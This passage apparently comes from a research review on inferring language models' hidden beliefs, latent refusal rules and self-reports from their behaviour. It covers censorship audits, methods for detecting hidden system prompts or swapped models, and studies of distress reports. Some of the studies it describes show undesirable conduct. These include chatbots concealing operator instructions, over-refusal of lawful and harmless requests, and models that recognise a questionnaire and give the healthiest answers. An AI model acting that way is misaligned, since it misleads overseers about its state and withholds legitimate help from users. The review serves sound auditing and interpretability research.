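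### One hidden belief behind many answers

Choice regression works when the researcher can list the attributes of each option. A belief is harder to measure because a model can express it in many ways. For example, it could express the belief that a patient probably has kidney disease by stating a percentage, recommending a test or accepting a bet. Each answer also depends on the wording of the prompt and on chance.

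Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat all such answers as noisy measurements of one latent variable, an unobserved quantity that accounts for how the answers go together. For each case, $z$ is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the model's degree of belief that something is true. If prompt $j$ asks for a yes/no decision, the probability of the action $a = 1$ is given by

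$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. The number $\alpha_j$ captures how readily the model acts on that prompt in general, and $\beta_j$ captures how sharply its decision depends on the belief.

If $z = 0.7$, the odds are 7 to 3 and $\text{logit}(z) \approx 0.85$. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, the log-odds of acting are twice that, about 1.69, so the model would act with a probability of about 0.84, or in roughly five out of six samples. It would act half the time at $z = 0.5$. In general, the prompt's decision threshold is the point where the model acts half the time, which is $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$.

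In practice the researcher sees the answers and has to infer $z$ from them. Suppose a second prompt describes a more drastic action, with $\alpha = -3$ and $\beta = 2$, so its threshold is about 0.82. The model acts on the first prompt and declines on the second. To keep the arithmetic short, let $z$ be 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9, each equally likely beforehand.

| Possible $z$ | Chance of acting on the first prompt | Chance of declining on the second | Chance of both | Probability of this $z$, given both answers |
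|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 19% |

Two answers already favour the middle value, and more answers would narrow the estimate. The calculation multiplies the two chances because the answers are assumed to be independent once $z$ is fixed. Smolin and Wilder apply the same calculation to every value between 0 and 1 and estimate from the data how common each value is.

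The yes/no decisions alone don't determine the scale of $z$. If every $\text{logit}(z)$ were twice as large and every $\beta_j$ half as large, the predictions would be identical. Smolin and Wilder set the scale with a prompt that asks for a numerical probability, and assume that the model's stated probability equals $z$ on average. A $z$ of 0.7 therefore means the model would state about 70 percent on average if asked.

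### Why the response functions need limits

If nothing restricts how the answers depend on a single number $z$, then $z$ can fit any set of answers perfectly and still have nothing to do with belief. For example, with 16 yes/no prompts, the first 16 binary digits of $z$ could list the answers, and each prompt's function could return the digit for that prompt.

The condition $\beta_j > 0$ rules this out by requiring that a higher $z$ make the model more likely to act on *every* prompt where acting makes sense if the event is true. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derived this requirement from decision theory in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They showed that if an agent roughly maximises some set of preferences, then as its belief in the event rises, its choices must shift towards the actions that are better when the event is true. This holds even if nobody knows the agent's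 preferences.

Smolin and Wilder also tried loosening the restrictions, once by letting each response follow a flexible rising curve and once by giving each case two hidden numbers. Neither change improved predictions of the answers noticeably, so one number and a simple curve were enough for these prompts.

### Predicting answers to held-out prompts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had produced the higher average outcome. Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case: one for a numerical probability, two for a rating or a probability range, and 13 for a decision.

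For each model and domain, the researchers set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and fitted the response curves on the rest. On each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring $z$ from the decisions and predicting the answers to the probability questions, so no answer was used to predict itself.

For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers ($R^2$). The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, whose answers still rose with $z$, but weakly and noisily.

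In this test the researchers had already seen how the model answered each type of prompt on other cases. A harder test left out a whole type of instruction. Four of the decision prompts told the model to act if the probability was above a stated threshold, four gave the relative severity of the two possible errors, and four offered a bet. The researchers matched the prompts so that all three types called for the same decision. For example, a bet that wins 4 points if the event is true and loses 1 if it isn't is worth taking when the probability is above $1/(4+1)$, or 20 percent.

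The stated threshold $\tau_j$ then takes the place of the separately fitted curve:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)].$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all three types of instruction, so the researchers could fit them on two types and predict the third, or fit them in two domains and predict decisions in another. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly, and $R^2$ stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This is better evidence for a single underlying belief than the first test, because the researchers fitted the parameters without any examples of the new kind of decision.

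Part of this success may come from the cases themselves. Any sensible respondent should think kidney disease more likely in an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' behaviour was the best predictor of a model's own, and the same could be true here. Someone could check by inferring $z$ from one model's answers and using it to predict another's. If it predicted both models' answers equally well, $z$ would mostly measure the evidence in the prompt rather than anything specific to the model.

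### How well stated probabilities measure the belief

To avoid asking 16 questions about every case, Smolin and Wilder also inferred $z$ from the stated probability alone. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For instance, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability would give more than 0.86. For weaker models, it was a much poorer substitute.

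Self-report did better here than in most of the earlier experiments, probably because of the kind of question asked. "How likely is it that this patient has kidney disease?" is about the patient, so the model can answer it from the same facts it uses to decide on a test, without any information about its own workings.

In medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues tested whether a model's decision contained information about the true diagnosis that its stated probability did not. If a doctor gives two patients the same 30 percent risk but treats only the one who turns out to be ill, the doctor has used information that the figure doesn't express. The decisions contained some extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15 percent for Llama 4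 Scout. Even if a model's decisions had added nothing, they say, this would be closer to failing to disprove its stated belief than to proving it, because a skilled enough liar could produce the same result.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but ignored it when deciding, and acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty even when the penalties were severe. This is less favorable than Smolin and Wilder's result, but both can hold, because a model can rank cases consistently and still use the wrong threshold. If it always acts above 50 percent, whatever the penalty, $z$ will predict its decisions very well even though they are bad.

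Smolin and Wilder saw a milder form of this in weaker models, which often needed a higher $z$ to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. The strongest model they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra, was close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. The weaker models may have been more cautious about bets, or the word "bet" may have lowered their belief. The fitted curve can't distinguish these explanations because either would change $\alpha_j$ in the same way. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by telling models exactly which preferences to act on and using tasks where the correct probability is known.

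### What one number leaves out

A good fit shows that one number per case predicts a model's behaviour across many prompts. Some philosophers think belief requires only this kind of predictive success, but Smolin and Wilder don't take a position on that.

The probability a model gives depends partly on the reasoning it has already written. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The same chatbot can therefore hold noticeably different beliefs about the same patient in two conversations, and a $z$ inferred in one may predict decisions in the other less well.

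$z$ also doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a belief. If two people start with no opinion about a coin, and one sees one head in two tosses while the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should put the chance of heads at 50 percent. After one more head, the first should move to 60 percent and the second only to about 51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to measure how many new tosses a model's existing belief was worth. A belief based on 64 tosses should be worth 64. In nine open models, it was worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

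The models came much closer when they first wrote out the counts in their reasoning. The same 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either format. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how confident to be in it by rereading the text. A test like Smolin and Wilder's would not detect this because it never adds new evidence.

The fit also doesn't show where the network stores $z$, or whether it stores any such number. The network might compute something like a probability once and use it for every answer, or work out each answer separately from the same facts. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues looked for signs of fitted quantities inside GPT-OSS-20B as it played a game, in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026). One of four buttons lit up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, and the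 model had to identify the button that lit up red more often. The researchers used its choices to estimate how well it retained earlier evidence and how strongly that evidence guided its final answer.

In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11 of 15. The fitted behavioural model predicted that GPT-OSS-20B would follow the switch with high reasoning effort and stay with C with low effort. GPT-OSS-20B's activations matched this prediction. With high effort, they moved from the region associated with choosing C to the one associated with A, though a few rounds late, and with low effort they stayed near C. But this was a single example, and the activations might track GPT-OSS-20B's current choice without containing the fitted quantities. Showing that the network uses those quantities would require changing the activations and checking whether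 its choices change as predicted.

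## Inferring hidden rules from refusals and response patterns

Suppose a shop's chatbot won't compare the shop's prices with a competitor's and says it has no information about other companies. That may be true, but the refusal may still come from an instruction in the system prompt that the chatbot never mentions. An observer who can't see the system prompt can look for the rule by comparing the requests the chatbot refuses with similar ones it answers. A rule or restriction inferred from a pattern of responses is called a latent constraint. The evidence for it, as for the hidden belief that Smolin and Wilder estimated, is that it predicts responses to new prompts.

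### Four sources of the same refusal

The shop's chatbot might refuse because of its training, the operator's instructions in the system prompt, a filter outside the model, or a lack of ability or knowledge. Any of these causes can produce the same wording, so the researcher has to change one of them and see whether the refusal goes away.

The best way to test whether operator instructions caused a refusal is to ask the same model without them. If the model answers the price question through its developer's interface, something the shop added caused the refusal. If it still refuses, the developer may have added a system prompt. Researchers can rule this out by running an open model on their own computer.

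An external filter is a separate program that blocks a prompt or a response, whatever the model would have written. Sometimes an error code reveals the filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's interface returned the message "Content Exists Risk" in place of some answers. A better test is to access the same model through a different service. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through its maker's own interface and answered all 20 through a third-party service. Two of the refusals concerned the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong in passing. Six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

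If a model still refuses when researchers run its weights themselves, the refusal can't come from the provider's filter. According to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an earlier study traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to the weights as well as the interface.

A researcher can check whether a model lacks an ability by requesting the same kind of work on a harmless topic. Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The model's training data may have contained little about him, since censorship has removed such material from much of the Chinese internet, or the model may have learned to evade the question. A correct answer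 to the same question in English would show that the model had the information.

If these checks rule out other explanations for a refusal, the remaining explanation is a trained disposition. A model with such a disposition usually still refuses when the request is paraphrased, because training tends to tie a refusal to a subject more than to an exact word. But a filter that uses a language model can also block a paraphrased request, so this test is best at detecting simple keyword filters.

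A pattern of refusals can also have more than one source. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), Quelle, Bright and colleagues asked models to write social media posts promoting various claims. As controls, they used 50 harmless political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, each in four prompt versions. Kimi K3 complied with 88 percent of the harmless requests and 24 percent of the China-critical ones. Its provider's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, or 27.5 percent. If the model had complied with every blocked prompt, its compliance rate would still have been only about 52 percent, so the filter explains less than half of the gap.

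The harmless claims also show how cautious a model is in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 percent of them, so some of its refusals elsewhere may have little to do with the particular claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of harmless claims but only 18 percent of China-critical ones, which suggests a much more specific restriction.

The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show why the model refused. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing information and requests that make no sense, while "should not" covers reasons such as privacy, the law and operator instructions. They found that the categories inevitably overlap. For example, a model that can't draw has two reasons to refuse a request for a violent image, and its refusal may include only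 one.

They also left operator instructions out of the data for their automatic classifier, because public training datasets rarely include system prompts. Outside auditors rarely see system prompts either. The classifier can sort the reasons models give, but those reasons are self-reports.

### Mapping the refused topics

Researchers first tried to predict refusals from the prompt. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), Reuter and Schulze labelled ChatGPT's responses to 1,706 prompts by hand. They found a continuum between answers and refusals rather than the clean split they had expected. Some responses changed the subject, and others disowned an answer before giving it. A classifier recognised refusals from the response with 96.5 percent accuracy. Predicting refusals from the prompt alone was 75.9 percent accurate on questions from the website Quora.

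The second figure, the classifier's accuracy, is only slightly higher than the accuracy of always predicting that ChatGPT would answer. ChatGPT answered 93 percent of the 400 sincere questions in the sample and 53 percent of the 600 insincere ones, so that prediction would have been right about 69 percent of the time.

The word "Trump" was among the best predictors of refusal, but Reuter and Schulze couldn't tell whether the name itself caused refusals or tended to appear in questions that ChatGPT would have refused anyway. Distinguishing the two requires prompts that differ only in the name.

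Both the classifier and the edits need suitable prompts from the researcher. Refusal mapping tries to find refused topics without starting from a list. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a program that gets a model to produce possible sensitive topics, removes duplicates and tests each remaining topic with new requests. If the model refuses at least half of the requests about a topic, the program records the topic and uses it to look for related ones.

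The separate test matters because the model may freely discuss a topic on its list. The form of the requests also matters. An early version used only questions about what the model thought of each topic, so it missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as questions about a chatbot's personal preferences.

Rager and colleagues tested the method on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety training data cover 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the method found 31 of these topics according to the paper's abstract, or 30 according to its results by category. This test measures how many known topics the method finds, but it can't measure how many refused topics the method misses in a model whose training data are secret.

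Rager and colleagues then mapped the topics refused by DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B retrained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. It refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and censorship, while the original Llama model answered them. Because one model was built from the other, the retraining probably caused these refusals. The researchers note that their method can't distinguish refusals that developers intended from those that spread from other training data.

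In a balanced sample of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B, 96 percent of refusals followed an empty chain of thought. But about 40 percent of the empty chains were followed by an answer, often a short one or one that repeated official Chinese positions. When the researchers forced an empty chain on 100 harmless requests, the model refused only three. An empty chain is therefore a useful sign of a refusal, but it is rarely enough to cause one.

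A map of refused topics applies only to the version tested. Perplexity had retrained the same model to remove its political censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision version answered questions on the China-related topics, but a compressed version, which stores each weight in 8 bits to save memory, refused ten groups of these topics. Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one. It fixed the problem in April 2025.

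### Narrowing down a political rule

The same list of refused topics can fit several rules. A model that refuses to discuss a protest in Beijing might be avoiding protests, China, criticism of a government or politics in general. Audits published in 2026 separate these possibilities by changing one feature at a time.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. With Chinese prompts, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 60 percent for the four Chinese models and from 0 to 2.8 percent for the five American ones. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain it. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than where the model came from. Eight of the nine models are versions of GPT-4o or older models, so the exact rates are out of date.

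In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newer models and tighter comparisons. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and set each activity in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models explicitly refused in English.

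| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The fictional places are a control edit, showing that naming an unfamiliar city doesn't trigger the refusals. The American models were also more likely to refuse requests about China, though this tendency was much weaker than in the Chinese developers' models.

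Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and whether the activity supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models refused 41.7 percent of requests to criticise the government and 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in support of it. If the models were following a rule against dissent, they would have refused the criticism more often. Organising people for something unrelated to politics raised refusals by only 8 points. The pattern is best summarised as a restriction on political organising, especially in China, that also blocks a good deal of plain criticism.

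Liu and colleagues tested whether the models refused requests for criticism because they couldn't tell criticism from organising. They had the models classify the requests in Chinese instead of acting on them. The three models that always cooperated labelled criticism correctly 95.2 percent of the time, so an inability to tell the two apart doesn't explain the refusals.

The rule looked weaker in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was 20 points, compared with 62 in English. This was partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting them as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

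Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so the audit doesn't show which of the four sources is responsible. It also doesn't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, although China's rules for AI services explicitly require political restrictions.

### Testing whether two sets of responses differ

A hidden instruction may cause no refusals but make a chatbot recommend one brand slightly more often, which nobody would notice in a single conversation. Researchers can use a two-sample test to look for any such difference. They give the same prompts to the unknown service and to a model under known conditions, such as an open model with no system prompt. They then calculate a distance between the two sets of responses and check whether it is larger than chance would produce.

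Suppose the known model answers a question about choosing a phone four times, in 50, 58, 61 and 66 words. A shop's chatbot that supposedly runs the same model answers the same question in 40, 44, 47 and 52 words. The averages are 58.75 and 45.75, so the distance is 13 words.

If both sets came from the same source, every way of labelling four of the eight answers "known" and the other four "shop" would be equally likely. The distance is 13 or more in only four of these 70 labellings: the real one, the one that swaps the 50-word and 52-word answers (a distance of 14), and the mirror image of each. The p-value is therefore $4/70 \approx 0.057$, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. If the sets had not overlapped, it would have been $2/70 \approx 0.029$, the lowest value possible with so few answers.

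Liu and colleagues used the same method on whole models. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But about 24 percent of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models Chinese and four American gave a difference at least that large, so their evidence for a political rule comes from the edited requests instead.

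Word counts miss most changes in content. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two responses have the same token. Call this similarity $k$, and let $x$ stand for known responses and $y$ for unknown ones. With bars for averages over pairs of responses to the same prompt, the distance is

$$D = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

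When both sets come from the same source, a known response resembles an unknown one about as much as it resembles another known one, so $D$ is close to zero. With more than a few responses there are too many labellings to list, so the researcher usually draws about a thousand at random. The researcher should shuffle labels only within each prompt, because answers to different questions differ even when they come from the same source.

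Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. They used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 responses per prompt from each source. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the test detected alterations a median of 77.4 percent of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter 1 percent threshold, and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released.

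The same approach can check for a particular system prompt, using a test called Prompt Detective that Levin and colleagues introduced in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). As *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it, the researcher runs the model with a suspected system prompt and compares its responses with the service's. The test converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists for each set of responses, and measures how similar the two averages are. Random relabelling again gives the p-value. The test can show that a service's instructions differ from a known text, but it doesn't reveal the instructions themselves.

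A significant difference also doesn't show what changed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and added each of three system messages in turn. Gao's test detected a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three where the message was a single space. This sensitivity is mostly useful for finding a hidden instruction, but all 10 results would be false alarms if they were used to accuse a provider of secretly swapping the model.

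Wang and colleagues compare which tools models pick when several would do the same job, such as three ways of creating a calendar entry. With 20 tasks and 50 responses to each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 cases with added messages.

Using both tests can help distinguish a changed prompt from a changed model. At five of nine commercial services, the provider reported processing more prompt tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests it had added text. Gao's test flagged all five services, but the tool test flagged only the one with the most extra tokens. The other four look like the claimed model with a hidden prompt. This is an inference, because the providers don't disclose their settings.

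A test can reveal a suspected rule only if its prompts touch on that rule. An instruction about competitors' prices may leave answers about history unchanged, so the test should include questions about prices. The model may also change between rounds of testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. A researcher who collects the known responses in March and the unknown ones in June may therefore detect only a model update. Monitoring that uses fewer tokens can reduce this risk. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a small change to the model can then alter the output.

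### Comparing the inferred rule with the stated one

Once researchers have inferred a rule, they can ask the model for its rules in a fresh conversation and compare what the stated and inferred rules predict. The most useful test cases are those where the predictions differ. Suppose a Chinese model says it declines political requests only when they involve violence or break the law. All of Liu's requests were lawful and nonviolent, so the stated rule predicts no refusals, while the inferred rule predicts many when the request is about organising in China. Even if the stated rule's prediction fails, the rule could still describe the model accurately, because a filter elsewhere in the service may be refusing the requests.

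Rager and colleagues made a simple version of this comparison by asking models directly which topics they refuse to discuss. Tulu-3-8B listed 28 of its 36 known forbidden topics, almost as many as the mapping program found, and with fewer prompts. DeepSeek-R1-70B's answers didn't reveal its China-related restrictions. A model's list of its own rules can therefore be nearly complete or omit the most important ones, and a user can't tell which from the list.

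Tulu's success is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. It named all 16 topics in the standard safety categories, such as privacy, misinformation and harmful language, but only 12 of the 20 in the other categories, such as questions with no definite answer. Anyone familiar with chatbots could have guessed most of the safety topics. Rager and colleagues didn't run the outside-observer control needed here, which is to have another model guess Tulu's topics.

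Published policies make agreement between a model's refusals and its description of them even harder to interpret. Anthropic published a constitution in 2022 and trained models to follow it, as von Recum and colleagues describe. A model can learn to refuse from examples that follow such a document, and learn to describe its refusals from the document itself or from explanations in the examples. The refusals and the description will then agree even if the description has no effect on what the model refuses. In China, the same published regulation could shape a model's training, its provider's filter and what the model says about its limits.

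A better test uses cases where a model's behaviour departs from the published policy, as when Liu's models often refused plain criticism. If one model can describe that departure and another with the same policy and record of refusals can't, the policy alone doesn't explain the description. Researchers can also train a model to follow an arbitrary rule that appears in no policy, as in experiments that implant hidden behaviours.

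## How reports of feelings, confidence and awareness change with wording

A developer can check a chatbot's prediction of its own behaviour by waiting to see what it does, and can check a rule it says it follows by trying requests that the rule covers. A chatbot's statement that it feels frustrated doesn't imply any such definite behaviour, since it could go on to work well or badly. Researchers can partly check reports of confidence by comparing them with accuracy, but they have no such check for reports of frustration or consciousness.

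Researchers can still vary the wording and context of the question and see which changes affect the model's report. They can ask for a word, a yes or no, or a number on a scale, and relabel the ends of that scale. They can assign the model a role, change the preceding conversation, or suggest how the model ought to feel. They can also ask the same question about someone else, such as the user. If the answers about the model and the user rise and fall together, they may only reflect the mood of the conversation.

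### Relief from a tool that did nothing

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models submit data to a validator that rejected every submission and required something new each time. With every action, the model also had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

In half of the 80 main runs, the model could also use a tool whose description recommended it for "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the model's processing state was back at baseline. In the other half, the model had a neutral tool that returned a message that the system was running normally. Szeider compared the model's rating when it used the tool with its rating at its next action.

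| Model | Change after the relief tool | Change after the neutral tool | Extra change with the relief tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.27 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | −1.42 ± 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −1.24 ± 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −0.77 ± 0.77 |

Ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after the relief tool, and Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test. The last column supports a more qualified conclusion. If a model uses the relief tool when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will tend to be lower anyway, so the fair comparison is with the neutral tool. In that comparison, the effect is clear for Claude, probable for Gemini and borderline for Grok. It could be zero for GPT-5.1, but that model rated its discomfort at only about 2 before using the tool, so its rating had little room to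 fall. The neutral-tool data are also limited for some models, because the models chose when to use the tools and Claude used the neutral one only ten times.

Szeider then tested the relief tool's description and its reply separately. The description alone produced about the full effect, a fall of 1.29 points. But the "neutral" reply in this condition still included the false claim that the model's processing state had been reset, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the soothing language from the effect of that claim.

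In another condition, the instructions warned the model that such language was cosmetic and told it to rate only its progress on the task. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell by more than a point after they used the tool. Claude never used it, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

The task stayed the same throughout, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. The models' internal states may well have changed, though. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain because the patient expects it to. The tool's description might similarly have altered the model's processing, and the lower rating might then be an accurate report of the new state. It's also possible that nothing relevant changed and the model wrote what suited the story. The responses fit both explanations, and under either one, a developer shouldn't take lower distress ratings as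 a sign that the work is going better.

The same test works for confidence. Szeider suggests giving the model a message such as "calibration complete" when nothing has happened, then checking whether its stated confidence rises. There is already reason to expect that it will, because Obadinma and Zhu (2025), whom Szeider cites, used adversarial prompts to make models' stated confidence stop matching their accuracy.

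### When the question disturbs the state

Deciding between the two accounts of the relief effect requires a measure of the state that doesn't depend on what the model says. Martorell (2026) used probes for this in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*. Small open models held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday matters such as planning meals. After each turn, the model rated how happy it was from 0 to 9 and answered separate questions about its interest, focus and impulsivity, without seeing its earlier ratings. For each concept, a probe measured the model's activations along the matching direction.

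The digits the models wrote were nearly useless, because a model tended to give the same one or two whatever the conversation. Martorell therefore used the probabilities behind them to compute an expected rating,

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i),$$

where $P(i)$ is the probability of the digit $i$. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its expected rating is 7.4. If those probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating falls to 7.1, although the most probable digit is still 7.

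In the paper's first version, these ratings matched the probes well. For the main model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the state the probes measured before the question. The match was much closer for some concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model. Steering the model along a concept's direction also changed its rating as expected. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports were a viable way to track a model's emotive states during a conversation.

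The latest version, retitled *Don't Ask*, withdraws most of that conclusion. Steering still changes the ratings, so they depend on something inside the model. But asking the question shifts the state that the probe measures, and the rating mostly follows the shifted state. Even that match may be partly artificial, because the probe then measures the same computation that produces the rating. The first version reported that self-reports improve with model size. The latest tests models of up to 27 billion parameters and finds that the link between the rating and the state before the question doesn't strengthen with size in either of the two model families compared.

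A model's rating of one feeling also often followed the probe for a different feeling more closely than the probe for the feeling being rated. Ratings of the four concepts tended to rise together, with a mean correlation of 0.23, whereas the probe readings before the question had a correlation of −0.10.

Martorell also asked the models to rate the user, and to rate "the assistant" in the third person. A model's self-rating was associated with its rating of the user at a strength of 0.27 to 0.38 on a standardised scale, depending on the concept. The association with its rating of the assistant, which is arguably itself, was only slightly stronger, at 0.31 to 0.44. For the concept of focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of the assistant. Larger models separated themselves from the user better, but their ratings were no more specific to the feeling in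 the question.

These results may not hold for frontier chatbots, because they come from compressed models that were asked about each concept in only one wording and gave a digit without reasoning first. The probes could also be measuring the emotional tone of the model's text. Martorell replies that a rating that doesn't follow the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure even so, which seems right.

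### Therapy clients and borrowed answers

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger framing in *When AI Takes the Couch*. They assigned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini the role of therapy client, asked them questions written for human patients, and assured them they could trust their therapist. They then had the models answer about twenty psychiatric and personality questionnaires in the same role.

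Grok and Gemini described their training as a painful past. Gemini compared reinforcement learning to having strict parents and called its safety corrections "algorithmic scar tissue". Questionnaire scores differed greatly depending on whether the questions came one at a time or all at once. With extended reasoning, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety when the questions came one at a time, which would count as moderate anxiety in a person, and 0 when they came all at once. On a worry questionnaire, its score fell from 80, the maximum, to 16, the minimum.

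With a whole questionnaire in view, ChatGPT and Grok often named the test and gave the healthiest answers. Gemini 3 Pro didn't, and its anxiety score was 15 with single questions and 19 with the full list. The reasoning setting mattered as well, since ChatGPT in its instant mode scored 0 for anxiety in both formats. (The paper's text and table disagree in places about which format raised scores, but its abstract supports the pattern for ChatGPT and Grok.)

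Khadangi and colleagues argue that the models' stories go beyond role-play because they stayed consistent over dozens of questions, matched the questionnaire scores and differed between models. They don't claim that the models suffer. None of the three findings is strong evidence of more than role-play. A model that can reread its earlier answers can keep its story consistent, and one that has just described itself as anxious will probably choose anxious answers on a questionnaire. Differences between models could come from how each developer trained its chatbot to talk about itself. The models also answered the questionnaires only in the client's role, so the study can't show how much of the distress they reported came from the role.

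Claude refused to play the client and insisted that it had no feelings or inner experiences, so these prompts don't make every chatbot produce a story of trauma.

A few examples in the prompt can also influence a report. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Konrad (2026) steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to 20 introspective questions. Konrad then asked each model, without steering, to say how it would answer if steered towards one of these emotions, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers produced under a different emotion, such as anger.

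Konrad measured the effect as

$$\Delta_\sigma = S(R, Y_\sigma) - S(R, Y_\tau),$$

where $R$ is the model's report, $Y_\sigma$ is the answer under the wrong steering, $Y_\tau$ is the answer under the steering named in the question, and $S$ is the overlap in words, from 0 to 1. A positive value means that the report is closer to the wrong answer.

| Model | No examples | Four wrong examples | An answer written under the right steering |
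|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.025 | +0.030 | −0.957 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.022 | +0.044 | −0.751 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 | +0.114 | −0.900 |

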